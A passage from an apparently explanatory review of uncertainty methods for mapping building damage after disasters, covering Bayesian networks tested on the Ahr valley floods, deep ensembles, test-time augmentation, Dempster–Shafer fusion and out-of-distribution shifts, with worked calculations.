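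4. The system discards everything outside the building footprints found in the earlier image, so a flooded field does not count as damage.

Only the decoder has distributions over its weights, while the networks that find the buildings have ordinary fixed weights. Hertel and colleagues chose this split so that the uncertainty would cover only the damage, since response teams care more about how badly a house is hit than about its exact outline. The drawback is that a house missing from the footprints gets neither a damage label nor an uncertainty estimate, so the map doesn't show that it was missed.

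They trained the building networks on OpenEarthMap, a collection of labelled aerial and satellite images from 44 countries, and then trained the decoder on xBD.

### A mean and a spread for every weight

The training method comes from Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*. In an ordinary network, a weight might have the value 0.4. In theirs, it has a bell curve with, say, a mean of 0.4 and a spread (standard deviation) of 0.2, and each pass through the network draws a new value:

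weight = mean + spread × random draw from a standard normal distribution

Training adjusts the mean and the spread of every weight to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = KL(q(weights) ‖ prior(weights)) − average over q of log p(training labels | images, weights)

Here q stands for the learned distribution. The second term becomes smaller when networks drawn from q give high probabilities to the correct training labels. The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q has moved from the prior, the distribution assumed before training. Hertel and colleagues use a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 as the prior. For a single weight, the first term is then

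½ × (mean² + spread² − 1 − ln spread²)

For a mean of 0.4, this comes to 1.21 with a spread of 0.2 and 0.40 with a spread of 0.5. The first term thus falls as the spread widens, until the spread reaches the width of the prior. The second term rises with the spread wherever a random change in the weight would produce wrong labels. Weights that the training images determine closely therefore keep a narrow spread, while those that matter little for the training labels can vary more. Minimising the loss brings q as close as its simple shape allows to the true distribution of the weights given the training data.

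Hertel and colleagues also multiply the first term by a scaling factor. Changing that factor would change the spreads, so the uncertainty depends partly on a value that an engineer chooses, like the dropout rate in Monte Carlo dropout.

Each weight that has a distribution requires two parameters instead of one. The Bayesian version of the network has 3.3 million parameters and the ordinary version has 2.7 million, which suggests that about 0.6 million weights, or roughly a fifth, have distributions.

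To label an image, the system averages N passes as Monte Carlo dropout does, except that each pass draws its weights from q:

p(class | images) ≈ (1 ÷ N) × sum over the N draws of p(class | images, drawn weights)

Each building gets the label with the highest average probability across the passes, and the maps show that average as the certainty. A house with even odds in every pass therefore has a certainty of only 50%, so an analyst could find it. The variance used in Bin and colleagues' system would miss this house because its odds don't change between passes.

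### Why start from a trained network

Training a Bayesian network from random starting values often fails when the network is large. In *Specifying Weight Priors in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks with Empirical Bayes* (Krishnan, Subedar and Tickoo, 2019), a Bayesian network trained this way classified 2.9% of a set of video clips correctly, compared with 85.1% for an ordinary network with the same layout. Random starting values did almost no harm in a small network that classifies handwritten digits (99.3% compared with 99.4%).

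Their remedy, called MOPED, is to train an ordinary network first and use its weights as the starting means. The starting spread of each weight is a fixed fraction of its size. Hertel and colleagues set that fraction to 0.5, so a weight trained to 0.4 starts with a mean of 0.4 and a spread of 0.2. The Bayesian network then starts from weights that already work and mainly has to learn how far each one can vary. On the video clips, MOPED brought the Bayesian network to 86.7%.

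BayeSiamMTL is much smaller but had the same problem. When Hertel and colleagues trained it on the original four damage levels of xBD, its overall competition score was 22.3% starting from random weights and 78.4% starting from trained weights, compared with 65.4% for the ordinary network. After they merged minor and major damage, the random start worked nearly as well as ordinary training. The difficulty of the task therefore seems to matter as well as the size of the network.

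### Seven draws for a label, 82 for its uncertainty

Hertel and colleagues measured how many draws they had to average before the results stabilized, meaning that one more draw changed a quantity by less than a thousandth of its value. The F1 scores stabilized after seven draws and the full set of probabilities after 82. They used 100 draws in their experiments.

The label settles after fewer draws than the probabilities do, because it depends only on which class is most probable. Suppose the probability of "destroyed" for one pixel has a true average of 0.05 and varies between draws with a standard deviation of 0.1. An average over seven draws is typically off by about 0.04, so it could easily be 0.01 or 0.09. With 82 draws, the typical error is about 0.01. An error of 0.04 doesn't change the label if "no visible damage" has an average of 0.9, but it could cause the pixel to be wrongly marked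 on a map that shows every place where "destroyed" has a probability above 0.075. A team that stops after seven draws to save time can use the labels but shouldn't rely on the small probabilities.

The draws also complicate the claim that the system needs little computation. Hertel and colleagues report that it uses 19.7 billion operations per image tile, compared with 130.8 billion for MambaBDA-Small, a larger damage classifier that scores 81.1% on the same four-level test. The lower figure is evidently for a single draw. Seven complete passes would require about 138 billion operations, slightly more than MambaBDA-Small, and 100 would require fifteen times as many as MambaBDA-Small. The total is lower if the building networks run once and only the decoder repeats, but the reduction depends on the decoder's share of the operations.

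### From 19 disasters to one valley

For the main test on xBD, Hertel and colleagues held out 20% of the images from each of the 19 disasters, so the network had trained on other images of every disaster in the test. It had not trained on any images of the Ahr valley. *AB2CD* (2023), a comparison of damage classifiers, had already used field data from the valley as an out-of-distribution test.

The Ahr images differ from xBD in resolution and mix of damage as well as location. They come from an aircraft, and each pixel covers 20 centimetres of ground after resampling, compared with 80 centimetres in xBD. A house ten metres wide is about 12 pixels across in xBD and 50 in the Ahr images. Slides from the German research project KI4FloodDamage, *Fernerkundungsbasiertes KI-Verfahren für Deutschland zur automatischen Erkennung von Hochwasserschäden* (2026), list 3,981 buildings in the valley with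 no visible damage, 4,790 damaged, 845 destroyed and 266 invalid. About 40% are undamaged, compared with about three quarters in xBD.

Hertel and colleagues compared three versions of their network that were trained without images of the Ahr valley. They also trained a fourth on Ahr images to show how well the network can perform with local data. The main score is the weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores of the classes and gives more weight to common ones. All figures are percentages.

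| Version | Weighted F1, xBD | Weighted F1, Ahr | F1 "damaged", Ahr | F1 "destroyed", Ahr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weights | 85.2 | 37.9 | 22.3 | 49.7 |
| Bayesian, random start | 83.5 | 45.2 | 37.3 | 47.2 |
| Bayesian, trained start | 89.4 | 53.7 | 51.2 | 50.0 |
| Trained on the Ahr valley | – | 75.3 | 81.9 | 65.0 |

All three versions trained on xBD did far worse in the valley. The ordinary network lost 47 points and the best Bayesian one lost 36. The version with the random start scored slightly lower than the ordinary network on xBD but beat it by 7.3 points in the valley, so a relief organisation choosing between the two by their xBD scores would have picked the worse one for the valley.

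### What the 42% measures

Hertel and colleagues summarise the result as a relative improvement of 42% on unfamiliar images. They take the distance between the ordinary network and the locally trained one as the possible gain, and work out how much of it the best Bayesian version achieves:

(53.7 − 37.9) ÷ (75.3 − 37.9) = 15.8 ÷ 37.4 ≈ 42%

By coincidence, dividing the gain by the starting score gives almost the same result, about 42% (15.8 ÷ 37.9). Neither calculation means the network made 42% fewer mistakes. By the first calculation, 58% of the gap to a locally trained network remains.

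The gain is also very uneven across damage classes. The Bayesian network closed 48% of the gap for "damaged" buildings, 13% for "no visible damage" and only 2% for "destroyed", where the F1 score rose from 49.7 to 50.0. The improvement would be noticeable to a planner estimating how many homes need repair, but hardly so to a rescue coordinator looking for collapsed houses.

### Bayesian weights or extra training?

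The ordinary network and the randomly started Bayesian one went through the same two stages of training, so comparing them best shows what the Bayesian weights contribute. These weights lowered the score by 1.7 points on xBD and raised it by 7.3 points in the Ahr valley. Hertel and colleagues attribute the gain to averaging over many sets of weights, which makes the network rely less on peculiarities of its training images.

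The best version added another 8.5 points in the valley. Unlike the randomly started version, it began from trained weights and then trained further on xBD, learning to find buildings and grade damage together. Hertel and colleagues do not report an ordinary network that received the same extra training, so part of the 8.5 points, and of the 42%, may not come from the Bayesian weights.

In seven tests on video, sound and images, Krishnan and colleagues found that starting a Bayesian network from trained weights made it at most 1.6 points more accurate than the ordinary network. BayeSiamMTL gained 4.2 points on xBD, and its F1 for "damaged" buildings rose from 53.7% to 69.7%. The measures and tasks differ, but the much larger gain suggests another cause.

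In the test with four damage levels, the score for finding buildings, as opposed to grading their damage, rose from 65.4% for the ordinary network to 78.2% for the best Bayesian one. The building networks have ordinary weights in every version, so if they alone determine this score, further training must explain the rise. But the decoder's output probably affects the score too, because the randomly started version scored only 48.5%, although its building networks should have been as good as the ordinary version's.

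Chance is another possible explanation, because Hertel and colleagues fixed the random seed and report one result per version. KI4FloodDamage lists a result from a related study by the same group, in which an ordinary network with the same layout, also trained only on xBD, reached a weighted F1 of 44.1% in the valley. That is 6.2 points above the ordinary network in the table and 1.1 below the randomly started Bayesian one. For "damaged" buildings, the related study's network scored 39.2%, against 37.3% for the randomly started Bayesian one. The two studies may have used different training settings or test images, so the comparison is rough. Still, if 44.1% is the fairer baseline, the best Bayesian network closes about 31% of the gap to local training instead of 42%.

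To settle the matter, someone would have to give the ordinary network the same further training, train each version with several random seeds, and test them all on the Ahr valley. This would take little compute because the network has only three million parameters.

Response teams may care more about how the Bayesian network compares with labelling a few local buildings. In the related study, an ordinary network reached 53.6% after adapting to five labelled Ahr buildings per class, about the same as the best Bayesian version without any local labels. With 75 buildings per class, it reached 56.3%. Methods that used building footprints and disaster intensity did better, at 65.0% and 71.3%. Bayesian weights are attractive in the first hours, before anyone has labelled a local building, and a team could combine them with local labels later.

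### No test of the flags

With a weighted F1 of 53.7%, many of the labels in the valley are wrong, so it matters whether the uncertainty estimates are higher for those labels. Hertel and colleagues describe their estimates as "calibrated", but they report no calibration error and no measure of how well the uncertainty ranks the errors, such as an AUROC or a risk-coverage curve. They compare the versions only by F1 scores. They refer readers to the supplement for how they divided the xBD images, not for a test of the uncertainty. They also don't compare the averaged probabilities with the softmax score of the ordinary network.

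Krishnan and colleagues tested their networks on a standard set of small photographs, discarding the most uncertain predictions step by step until half were left. The remaining predictions became more reliable as they did so. Hertel and colleagues could easily draw a risk-coverage curve for the nearly 10,000 Ahr buildings in much the same way.

Hertel and colleagues instead collected the averaged probabilities for all 2.35 billion pixels of their xBD test images and drew a histogram for each pair of true class and possible label. Most confusion involves the background, which they attribute partly to inaccurate building outlines in xBD. More worryingly, the probability of "destroyed" is close to 1 for many pixels of destroyed buildings and close to 0 for many others, with fewer in between. They conclude that the network occasionally mislabels pixels as confidently as it labels others correctly,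 and that these confident errors are a serious risk in practice.

The paper doesn't report how common the confident errors are, and the histograms can't show this because each covers the probability of only one class. For example, two destroyed pixels that both have a probability of 0.02 for "destroyed" fall into the same bar of the histogram for that class, even if their other probabilities differ widely. If one has 0.50 for "no visible damage" and 0.48 for "background", its highest probability is only 0.50, so a flag for low-confidence pixels would probably catch it. If the other has 0.97 for "no visible damage", its wrong label would look like one of the most certain on the map.

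The network also misclassifies destroyed buildings as intact more often than as damaged, even though neighbouring levels of damage look more alike. Hertel and colleagues suggest training with a loss that penalises large mistakes more than small ones, or predicting damage on a continuous scale. Either change might lead the network to label some of these destroyed buildings "damaged" instead of intact, which would at least draw some attention to them.

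The "invalid" class could have tested the uncertainty estimates. Human annotators used it for Ahr buildings whose damage they couldn't judge from the image, so good estimates should show high uncertainty there. The network had no examples of the class in xBD, and its F1 score for it was 0.0% in the ordinary and randomly started versions and 0.2% in the best one. These scores reveal little about its uncertainty, because a network can hardly predict a class missing from its training data, and even the version trained on the Ahr valley scored 0.0%. Hertel and colleagues report that the network mostly classified invalid pixels as intact buildings or background, but not whether it was less certain there than elsewhere. If it was just as certain, the map would show some buildings as intact even though annotators couldn't assess them.

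### Minimum and maximum damage

Hertel and colleagues turn the probabilities into several kinds of map. One colours each building by its label, with stronger colours where the network's prediction is more certain. They did not run experiments with users to test whether people under pressure read such shading correctly.

Another pair of maps shows the smallest and the largest plausible damage. The user chooses an interval, for example 85%. The remaining 15% is split into two halves of 7.5%, and 7.5% becomes the threshold. The minimum map shows the mildest damage level whose probability is above the threshold, and the maximum map shows the most severe one. Some invented houses illustrate the rule:

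| House | No visible damage | Damaged | Destroyed | Label | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.40 | no visible damage | no visible damage | destroyed |
| B | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.08 | damaged | no visible damage | destroyed |
| C | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | no visible damage | no visible damage | no visible damage |
| D | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | no visible damage | no visible damage | no visible damage |

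House A is the best example of why the maximum map is useful. An ordinary damage map would show it as intact, although the network puts the probability that it is destroyed at 40%. The maximum map shows it as "destroyed", which gives a rescue team a reason to look again.

Houses A and B have the same maximum, but that damage level is a fifth as likely for house B. To visit the most likely collapses first, a team needs the probabilities themselves, because the maximum map doesn't rank the houses. House C has a 10% chance of some damage, but its maximum is "no visible damage" because neither damage level passes the threshold by itself. If house D has collapsed, its classification is a confident error, and both the maximum map and the ordinary map miss the collapse.

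The two maps also give poor estimates of the total damage in a district. In a district with 1,000 houses like B, the probabilities add up to about 80 destroyed houses, but the minimum map shows none and the maximum map shows 1,000. In a district with 1,000 houses like C, the probabilities add up to 100 damaged or destroyed houses, but both maps show none. Someone planning shelter for the whole district can get a better estimate by adding up the probabilities, provided they are well calibrated.

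Hertel and colleagues compared the maps with the reference labels for one tile of the Ahr valley. The maximum map matched the labels better than the minimum map did, which suggests that the network underestimated the damage there. One tile is not enough to establish whether the same holds for the rest of the valley, or whether the true damage level lies between the minimum and the maximum for 85% of the buildings, as a reader would expect from an 85% interval. The rule guarantees only that the range contains at least 85% of the probability that the network assigns to the three damage levels, so the range will be too narrow if the network is overconfident.

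Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to choose the threshold. *Conformal Prediction for Image Segmentation Using Morphological Prediction Sets* (2025) describes the usual procedure. An analyst sets aside labelled examples that the network did not train on, measures how far its predictions are from the truth, and widens the predicted range until it would contain the truth for the desired share of cases. For damage maps, the threshold might become 2% instead of 7.5%. The range is guaranteed to contain the truth that often on a new map only if the examples come from the same distribution as the buildings on that map. A threshold tuned on xBD would therefore carry no guarantee in the Ahr valley, and a team would have to label some local buildings first.

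## Ensembles and disagreement between models

Two ordinary networks with the same layout as BayeSiamMTL scored differently in the Ahr valley, perhaps partly by chance. Random starting weights and the order of the training images affect what a network learns. A deep ensemble uses this variation by training several networks separately, having them label the same buildings, and treating their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. Yadav, Nascetti and Ban (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for EO Regression Tasks*, describe deep ensembles as the most widely used uncertainty method in studies of satellite data.

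### Several networks, one label

An ensemble of M networks works as follows:

1. Engineers train M networks with the same layout on the same images, each from different random starting weights.
2. Every network computes its own class probabilities for a building.
3. The system averages them, and the class with the highest average becomes the label.
4. The uncertainty comes either from the averaged probabilities, as in the softmax score, or from the variance between the M networks.

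An ensemble can average its networks' outputs before or after the softmax, and the choice can change the label. Suppose four networks give a house a 70% probability of damage and a fifth gives it 1%. The average probability is 56%, so the label is "damaged". If the system instead averages the raw outputs before applying the softmax, the probability is 44% and the label is "intact", because one very confident network outweighs four moderately confident ones. Either way, the chosen label has a probability of only about 56%, so a system that flags uncertain houses based on the averaged probabilities would probably flag this one.

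Monte Carlo dropout also averages many outputs, but all its passes use parts of one trained network. *VOLTA* (2026), a study of calibration methods, cites earlier work that attributes dropout's poor calibration to this lack of variety. It also notes that the original paper on deep ensembles found them much better than dropout on unfamiliar images.

Five networks need five times the training and five times the computing for every map. The extra computing per map matters little in a disaster. Bin and colleagues' network takes 0.016 seconds per image pair without dropout, so five of them would process 1,000 pairs in 80 seconds. The extra training matters more for a service such as HASTE, which trains a new network after each disaster. *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation* (2026) uses a version that needs less computation, in which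 one shared encoder extracts the image features and several decoders turn them into labels. However, all the decoders lack any information the encoder misses, and so do the dropout passes in Bin and colleagues' network.

### Rotated copies of one image

Test-time augmentation needs only one network. The system makes several altered copies of the image, runs the network on each, returns the outputs to the original orientation and averages them. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), a paper on medical images, uses the original image, two mirror images and three rotations, and takes the variance between the six outputs as the uncertainty estimate.

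Rotating an image does not change whether a house in it has collapsed. If the predicted label changes, the network has relied on something irrelevant, such as the house's position in the image. Recoloured copies test whether the label depends on the light or the sensor. They need more care, because a strong change of colour could make mud look like roof tiles. Dropout and ensembles vary the network instead of the image.

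Test-time augmentation misses errors that persist in every altered copy of an image. A network that mistakes brown mud for a brown roof will probably do so however the image is rotated. Augmentation also multiplies the running time by the number of copies, though it requires no extra training.

*BRIGHT* (2025), which presents a dataset of building damage, uses both augmentation and model averaging to make its damage maps more accurate. This use doesn't require disagreement between the models to be informative.

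### From an earthquake in Antakya to a fire in Lahaina

Soleimani-Babakamali, Soleimani and colleagues (2025), in *Turkiye Earthquake to Maui Wildfire*, combined the two techniques to apply a damage detector to a different hazard and region. They trained six networks on satellite images of Antakya after the Turkish earthquake of February 2023. They then tested the networks on Lahaina, the Hawaiian town that burned in August 2023, without training on any labels from the town.

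The six networks differ more from one another than the networks in an ordinary deep ensemble do. Three are convolutional and three are built around a transformer. In each group of three, one network uses only the satellite image, one adds a map of changes between the earlier and later images, and one adds a damage map that NASA publishes after major disasters. Soleimani-Babakamali and colleagues call adding these map layers "data fusion".

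The scores below are F1 scores averaged over the classes with equal weight. The two-class task separates damaged from undamaged buildings, and the three-class task also separates damaged buildings from collapsed ones.

| System | F1, two classes | F1, three classes |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, image only | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Transformer network, image only | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Transformer network with change map | 0.73 | 0.55 |
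| Six networks combined | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Six networks combined, four rotations each | 0.87 | 0.82 |

The headline gains, from 0.71 to 0.87 and from 0.40 to 0.82, are the differences between the image-only transformer and the last row of the table. Combining the six networks gave the same scores as the best single network. Nearly all of the gain on the two-class task, and about two thirds of it on the three-class task, appeared only when the researchers added the rotated copies. They did not report results for a single network with rotated copies, so the table doesn't show whether the rotations would have worked as well without the ensemble.

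The ensemble still had a practical advantage, because combining all six networks avoided the risk of picking a poor one. On the Antakya images, the networks had nearly identical pixel accuracies, between 95.6% and 95.9%, but in Lahaina their two-class scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.73, with an average of 0.59. A response team that had picked one network by its accuracy in Antakya could easily have ended up with one that did poorly in Lahaina.

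These figures come from one town. The paper's conclusion gives the three-class improvement as 0.50 to 0.91, but its abstract and results table give 0.40 to 0.82.

The system also discards disagreement between its six networks instead of using it to flag uncertain blocks. It divides the town into blocks about 150 metres wide and labels every building in a block undamaged if fewer than four networks find damage there. A block in which three networks find collapsed houses therefore looks the same on the map as one in which none do. Sending blocks on which the networks disagree to an analyst would have been safer.

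### Belief mass and conflict

*FADS-Fusion* maps the disagreement between its networks. It uses Dempster–Shafer theory to combine their outputs, replacing each network's probabilities with belief masses. A belief mass is the share of support given to one class or to a set of classes, and each network's masses sum to 1. Mass on the set "flooded or dry" favors neither class over the other.

Softmax probabilities leave nothing undecided, so engineers often apply a discount factor. Suppose network A gives a building an 87.5% probability of being flooded and network B gives it 25%. With a discount factor of 0.8, each network keeps 80% of its probabilities as masses, and the remaining 0.2 becomes undecided. Dempster's rule then multiplies every mass from A by every mass from B:

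| | B: flooded 0.2 | B: dry 0.6 | B: undecided 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: flooded 0.7 | 0.14 flooded | 0.42 conflict | 0.14 flooded |
| A: dry 0.1 | 0.02 conflict | 0.06 dry | 0.02 dry |
| A: undecided 0.2 | 0.04 flooded | 0.12 dry | 0.04 undecided |

Products that support incompatible classes count as conflict, which here adds up to 0.44. The rule removes the conflict and rescales the rest to sum to 1:

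combined mass for "flooded" = (0.14 + 0.14 + 0.04) ÷ (1 − 0.44) ≈ 0.57

"Dry" gets 0.36 and 0.07 stays undecided. The label is "flooded", and the conflict of 0.44 serves as its uncertainty.

Conflict reflects each network's own uncertainty as well as disagreement between networks. If both networks gave the building even odds of being damaged, their masses would be 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the conflict would be 0.32 even though the networks agree perfectly. Unlike variance, conflict can therefore flag a building that every network is unsure about.

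The rescaling can produce absurd labels when conflict is extreme. Suppose one network gives "no damage" 99% and "minor damage" 1%, while another gives "destroyed" 99% and "minor damage" 1%. Without a discount, the rule assigns "minor damage" a mass of 1 because it is the only class to which both networks give any probability. With the discount factor of 0.8, "no damage" and "destroyed" get 0.44 each and "minor damage" gets 0.01. A map made with this rule needs to show the conflict beside the label.

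*FADS-Fusion* tests the method on SpaceNet 8, a dataset of flooded roads and buildings introduced by Hänsch, Arndt and colleagues (2022). ROC-HCI's catalogue entry for the dataset, *SpaceNet 8*, lists 32,000 buildings and 1,300 kilometres of road in Germany, Louisiana and an undisclosed location. The FADS-Fusion tool combined the dataset's baseline network with another network that compares images from before and after the flood. Mean average precision, which summarizes precision across levels of recall, rose by 1.93% over the baseline. Precision rose by 12.3% and recall fell by 15.0%.

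The combined map has fewer false alarms but misses more flooded buildings. If the baseline found 80 of 100 flooded buildings, the combination would find about 65 to 68, depending on whether the 15% drop is in percentage points or relative to the baseline. A planner with few inspectors might accept that, but a rescue coordinator probably would not unless the flags recovered most of the missed buildings.

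The uncertainty maps show where the two networks' evidence conflicts and where a human should look again. Higher uncertainty was associated with worse performance, but the relationship varied with location and how the uncertainty was weighted by class. A threshold tuned on one flood may therefore flag too much or too little on another.

### Disagreement compared with plain softmax

How well ensembles find errors, compared with one network's softmax score, is a separate question from how accurately they label. Rey, Mnih and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test on satellite images in *Uncertainty evaluation of segmentation models for Earth observation*. They used ensembles of five networks to map crops in France and forest types worldwide at 10 metres per pixel, which is far too coarse to judge single houses.

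The ensembles made better maps. With the best network design, mean intersection over union rose from 64.8% to 66.2% on the crops and from 66.0% to 68.5% on the forests. This measure divides the area shared by the predicted and true patches of a class by the total area they cover, then averages the result over classes.

But the ensembles were no better than single networks at identifying misclassified pixels. Rey and colleagues report this comparison as precision-recall curves, without summary figures. A single network's softmax score did as well as an ensemble's or slightly better, and the variance between the five networks did quite poorly. When the researchers removed the most uncertain pixels from the maps, the ensembles performed better because they had made fewer errors to begin with. Network design mattered much more than the uncertainty method, and transformers clearly outperformed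 convolutional networks.

An image's average uncertainty was closely related to the quality of its map. A response team might therefore use this average to choose which maps an analyst should redo, even where uncertainty ranks individual pixels badly.

Rey and colleagues did not test dropout. *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025) tested it on driving scenes and found that ensembles of four networks did best on most measures of error ranking and of detecting unfamiliar objects. One of those measures, the area under the risk-coverage curve, also improves with accuracy, so the result doesn't show that the ensembles ranked their errors better.

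*Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) avoids that problem by comparing several scores from an ensemble. The area under the curve, where lower is better, was 0.031 for the softmax score, 0.036 for the variance and 0.045 for mutual information. Mutual information, which isolates the disagreement between networks, was therefore the worst of the three at ranking errors. Ultrasound images are very different from damage maps, but the order matches what Rey and colleagues found for variance.

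### When five models make the same mistake

Disagreement between networks can reveal an error only if at least one network doesn't make it. Suppose five networks each label 1,000 buildings as damaged or intact and get 10% wrong, and the map shows the majority label. The outcome depends on whether their errors fall on the same buildings. In the middle column below, half of each network's errors fall on the same 50 buildings and the rest are independent.

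| Number of buildings | Independent errors | Half shared | All shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label on the map | 9 | 51 | 100 |
| Networks disagree | 410 | 225 | 0 |
| Networks disagree and the label is wrong | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| All five agree on the wrong label | 0 | 50 | 100 |

Suppose five networks each label 1,000 buildings as damaged or undamaged, and each network mislabels 10% of them. If their errors are independent, all five agree on a wrong label for about one building in 100,000. Checking only the 81 or so buildings with a three-to-two vote would then catch about 95% of the errors in the majority-vote map. If the networks all make the same errors, the ensemble is as wrong as a single network, and no errors are flagged because the votes never split.

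In the middle column, the ensemble reduces the number of wrong labels from 100 to 51. An analyst who checked all 225 disputed buildings would find only one of the remaining errors, whereas checking 225 buildings at random would find about eleven. Averaging has removed most of the errors on which the networks differed, but it left the 50 on which they agree.

Five networks can agree on a wrong label even when each gives it a probability of only 60%. Counting their votes misses this low confidence, which may explain why the softmax score detects errors better than disagreement does.

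Models trained on the same data are likely to make the same errors. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025) found substantial correlations between models' errors, particularly where the models had similar algorithms, training data or foundation models. In *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026), an ensemble of ten networks predicted the deformation of a car's bumper beam more accurately than a dropout network did. However, the ensemble's uncertainty range contained the reference value at only 42% of time steps on average, because all ten networks had the same bias.

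Most damage classifiers learn from xBD, and *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery* shows that they share at least one weakness, which is that they classify a building partly by its neighbours. Nine classifiers each missed between a third and a half of the damaged buildings whose neighbours were mostly intact. The researchers also pasted intact buildings, with their pixels unchanged, among heavily damaged ones. The seven classifiers tested on these images each labelled between 73% and 87% of the pasted buildings as damaged. At these rates, a majority vote of the seven would be wrong for at least 65% of the buildings, however the errors overlap.

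Adding more networks of the same kind raised the overall score but hardly helped with buildings that differ from their neighbours, such as a collapsed building among intact ones. When the study combined two and then three similar networks, the F1 score averaged over all damage levels rose from 0.785 for one network to 0.795 and 0.799. Accuracy on buildings that differ from their neighbours, giving equal weight to damaged and intact ones, rose only from 66.9% to 67.0% and 67.4%.

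Accepting a label because two models agree on it is risky, since both may make the same error. *DamageArbiter* (2026), a system for grading damage in street-view photographs, accepts labels when two different kinds of model agree and sends only disputed labels to an arbitration step, which can't correct errors the models share.

Networks with different inputs are more promising. *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery* replaced the two extra networks with one that used only the pixels of the building and a narrow rim around it, and another trained on buildings with swapped surroundings. It multiplied the three networks' probabilities to get a label, and accuracy on the atypical buildings rose to 70.1%, with an F1 score of 0.796. The paper could also have flagged the buildings on which the networks disagreed, since a house that looks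 intact by itself but damaged in its street is a good candidate for a human check.

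## Disasters the model has not seen

The networks in an ensemble share many errors because they learned from the same past disasters. A response team always works on a new disaster, and the images may come from a different satellite or show unfamiliar types of houses or damage. Researchers call such images out-of-distribution. Flagging is harder on these images because the classifier makes more errors and its uncertainty may no longer be higher for the buildings it misclassifies.

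### What changes between disasters

Some changes come from the sensor and its viewing angle. *AB2CD* isolated the effect of resolution by coarsening the test images given to a network trained on xBD. The F1 score for telling damaged buildings from intact ones was 0.73 at two metres per pixel, but almost zero beyond four metres. The network needed pixels of one metre or less to tell the four damage levels apart. Building footprints can also be misaligned with the image, for example when a satellite views a town at an angle. In an image of the Turkish town of İslahiye, taken the day after the earthquakes of February 2023, the offset was up to 5 metres, or ten pixels.

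Regions also differ in their buildings and in how damage is spread among those buildings. According to *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery*, only 10% of the damaged buildings in xBD's non-flood disasters have mostly intact surroundings, compared with 43% in İslahiye. A classifier that judges a house by its neighbours will therefore miss more damaged houses in İslahiye, even if each house resembles those in its training data.

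The hazard changes what damage looks like. Hurricanes damage roofs, while floods often ruin the inside of a house and leave the roof untouched, so a classifier trained on storms may label a flooded house undamaged. *AB2CD* trained a network further on floods alone. The network's F1 score on flooded buildings rose from 0.73 to 0.79 for major damage and from 0.46 to 0.50 for "destroyed", but its score for telling damaged from intact buildings fell from 0.85 to 0.83.

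Real disasters usually combine these changes, as the Ahr valley floods did. The share of damaged buildings changes too. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Transferability and Discriminability via Positive-Unlabeled Domain Adaptation for Building Damage Mapping*, describe the images from any disaster as a mixture:

all buildings = share damaged × damaged buildings + share intact × intact buildings

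They call a change in the shares a damage-proportion shift, and a change in what damaged or intact buildings look like a damage-appearance shift.

A damage-proportion shift can upset flagging even if every building looks familiar. Take a well-calibrated classifier trained where 25% of buildings were damaged, and use it in a town where 60% are. Bayes' rule gives the correction:

new odds of damage = old odds × (0.60 ÷ 0.40) ÷ (0.25 ÷ 0.75) = old odds × 4.5

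| House | Damage probability from the classifier | Label | Uncertainty | Corrected damage probability | Chance that the label is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15% | intact | 15% | 44% | 44% |
| B | 40% | intact | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| C | 60% | damaged | 40% | 87% | 13% |

Houses B and C have the same uncertainty, but B's label is almost six times as likely to be wrong. An analyst who checks the houses with the highest uncertainty first would reach house A last, although its label is more likely to be wrong than C's. A team with a rough estimate of the share of damaged buildings can make this correction without retraining the network, but no such formula exists for a damage-appearance shift.

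### Whole disasters held out of training

Testing a classifier on new images of disasters it was trained on hides most of these changes. *Multi-Hazard and Spatial Transferability of a CNN for Automated Building Damage Assessment* (Valentijn, Margutti and colleagues, 2020) was among the first studies to test on whole disasters left out of training. From a set of 175,289 xBD buildings in 13 disasters, the researchers held out a tornado in Joplin, Missouri, and a flood in Nepal, one at a time. For comparison, they also trained the network on most of the buildings from the test disaster.

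After training on four other storms, the network reached 93% of the comparison score in Joplin. In Nepal, after training on a single American flood, it reached only 53% and labelled every building either "no damage" or "major damage". Adding more disasters to the training data did not help. Valentijn and colleagues had picked one of their easiest disasters and one of their hardest, so the two results suggest a range of performance rather than an average.

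They also asked why some disasters are harder than others and found no link with hazard, region or viewing angle. However, they looked for this link in networks trained and tested on the same disaster, so hazard and region may still matter when a classifier is applied to a new one.

Most of the errors in Joplin lay along the edge of the tornado's path, where damage is hardest to grade. A team could use a map of the path, without an uncertainty estimate, to find those buildings and send them to an analyst.

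*AB2CD* later held out eight xBD disasters in three groups. It sets the results beside scores that match those of its ensemble, but a fairer comparison is with the single network used in the test:

| F1 score | Usual xBD test images | Average over held-out disasters |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged or intact | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| No damage | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Minor damage | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Major damage | 0.77 | 0.51 |
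| Destroyed | 0.87 | 0.84 |

The network found damage about as well as before, but its score for major damage fell by a third. The test was also fairly easy, because the training data always included another disaster with the same hazard. Wang and colleagues ran a harder test by removing every tornado from the training data before testing on Joplin. Their method uses some labels from the new disaster, but only for damaged buildings (400 for Joplin and 50 for each of two Los Angeles fires).

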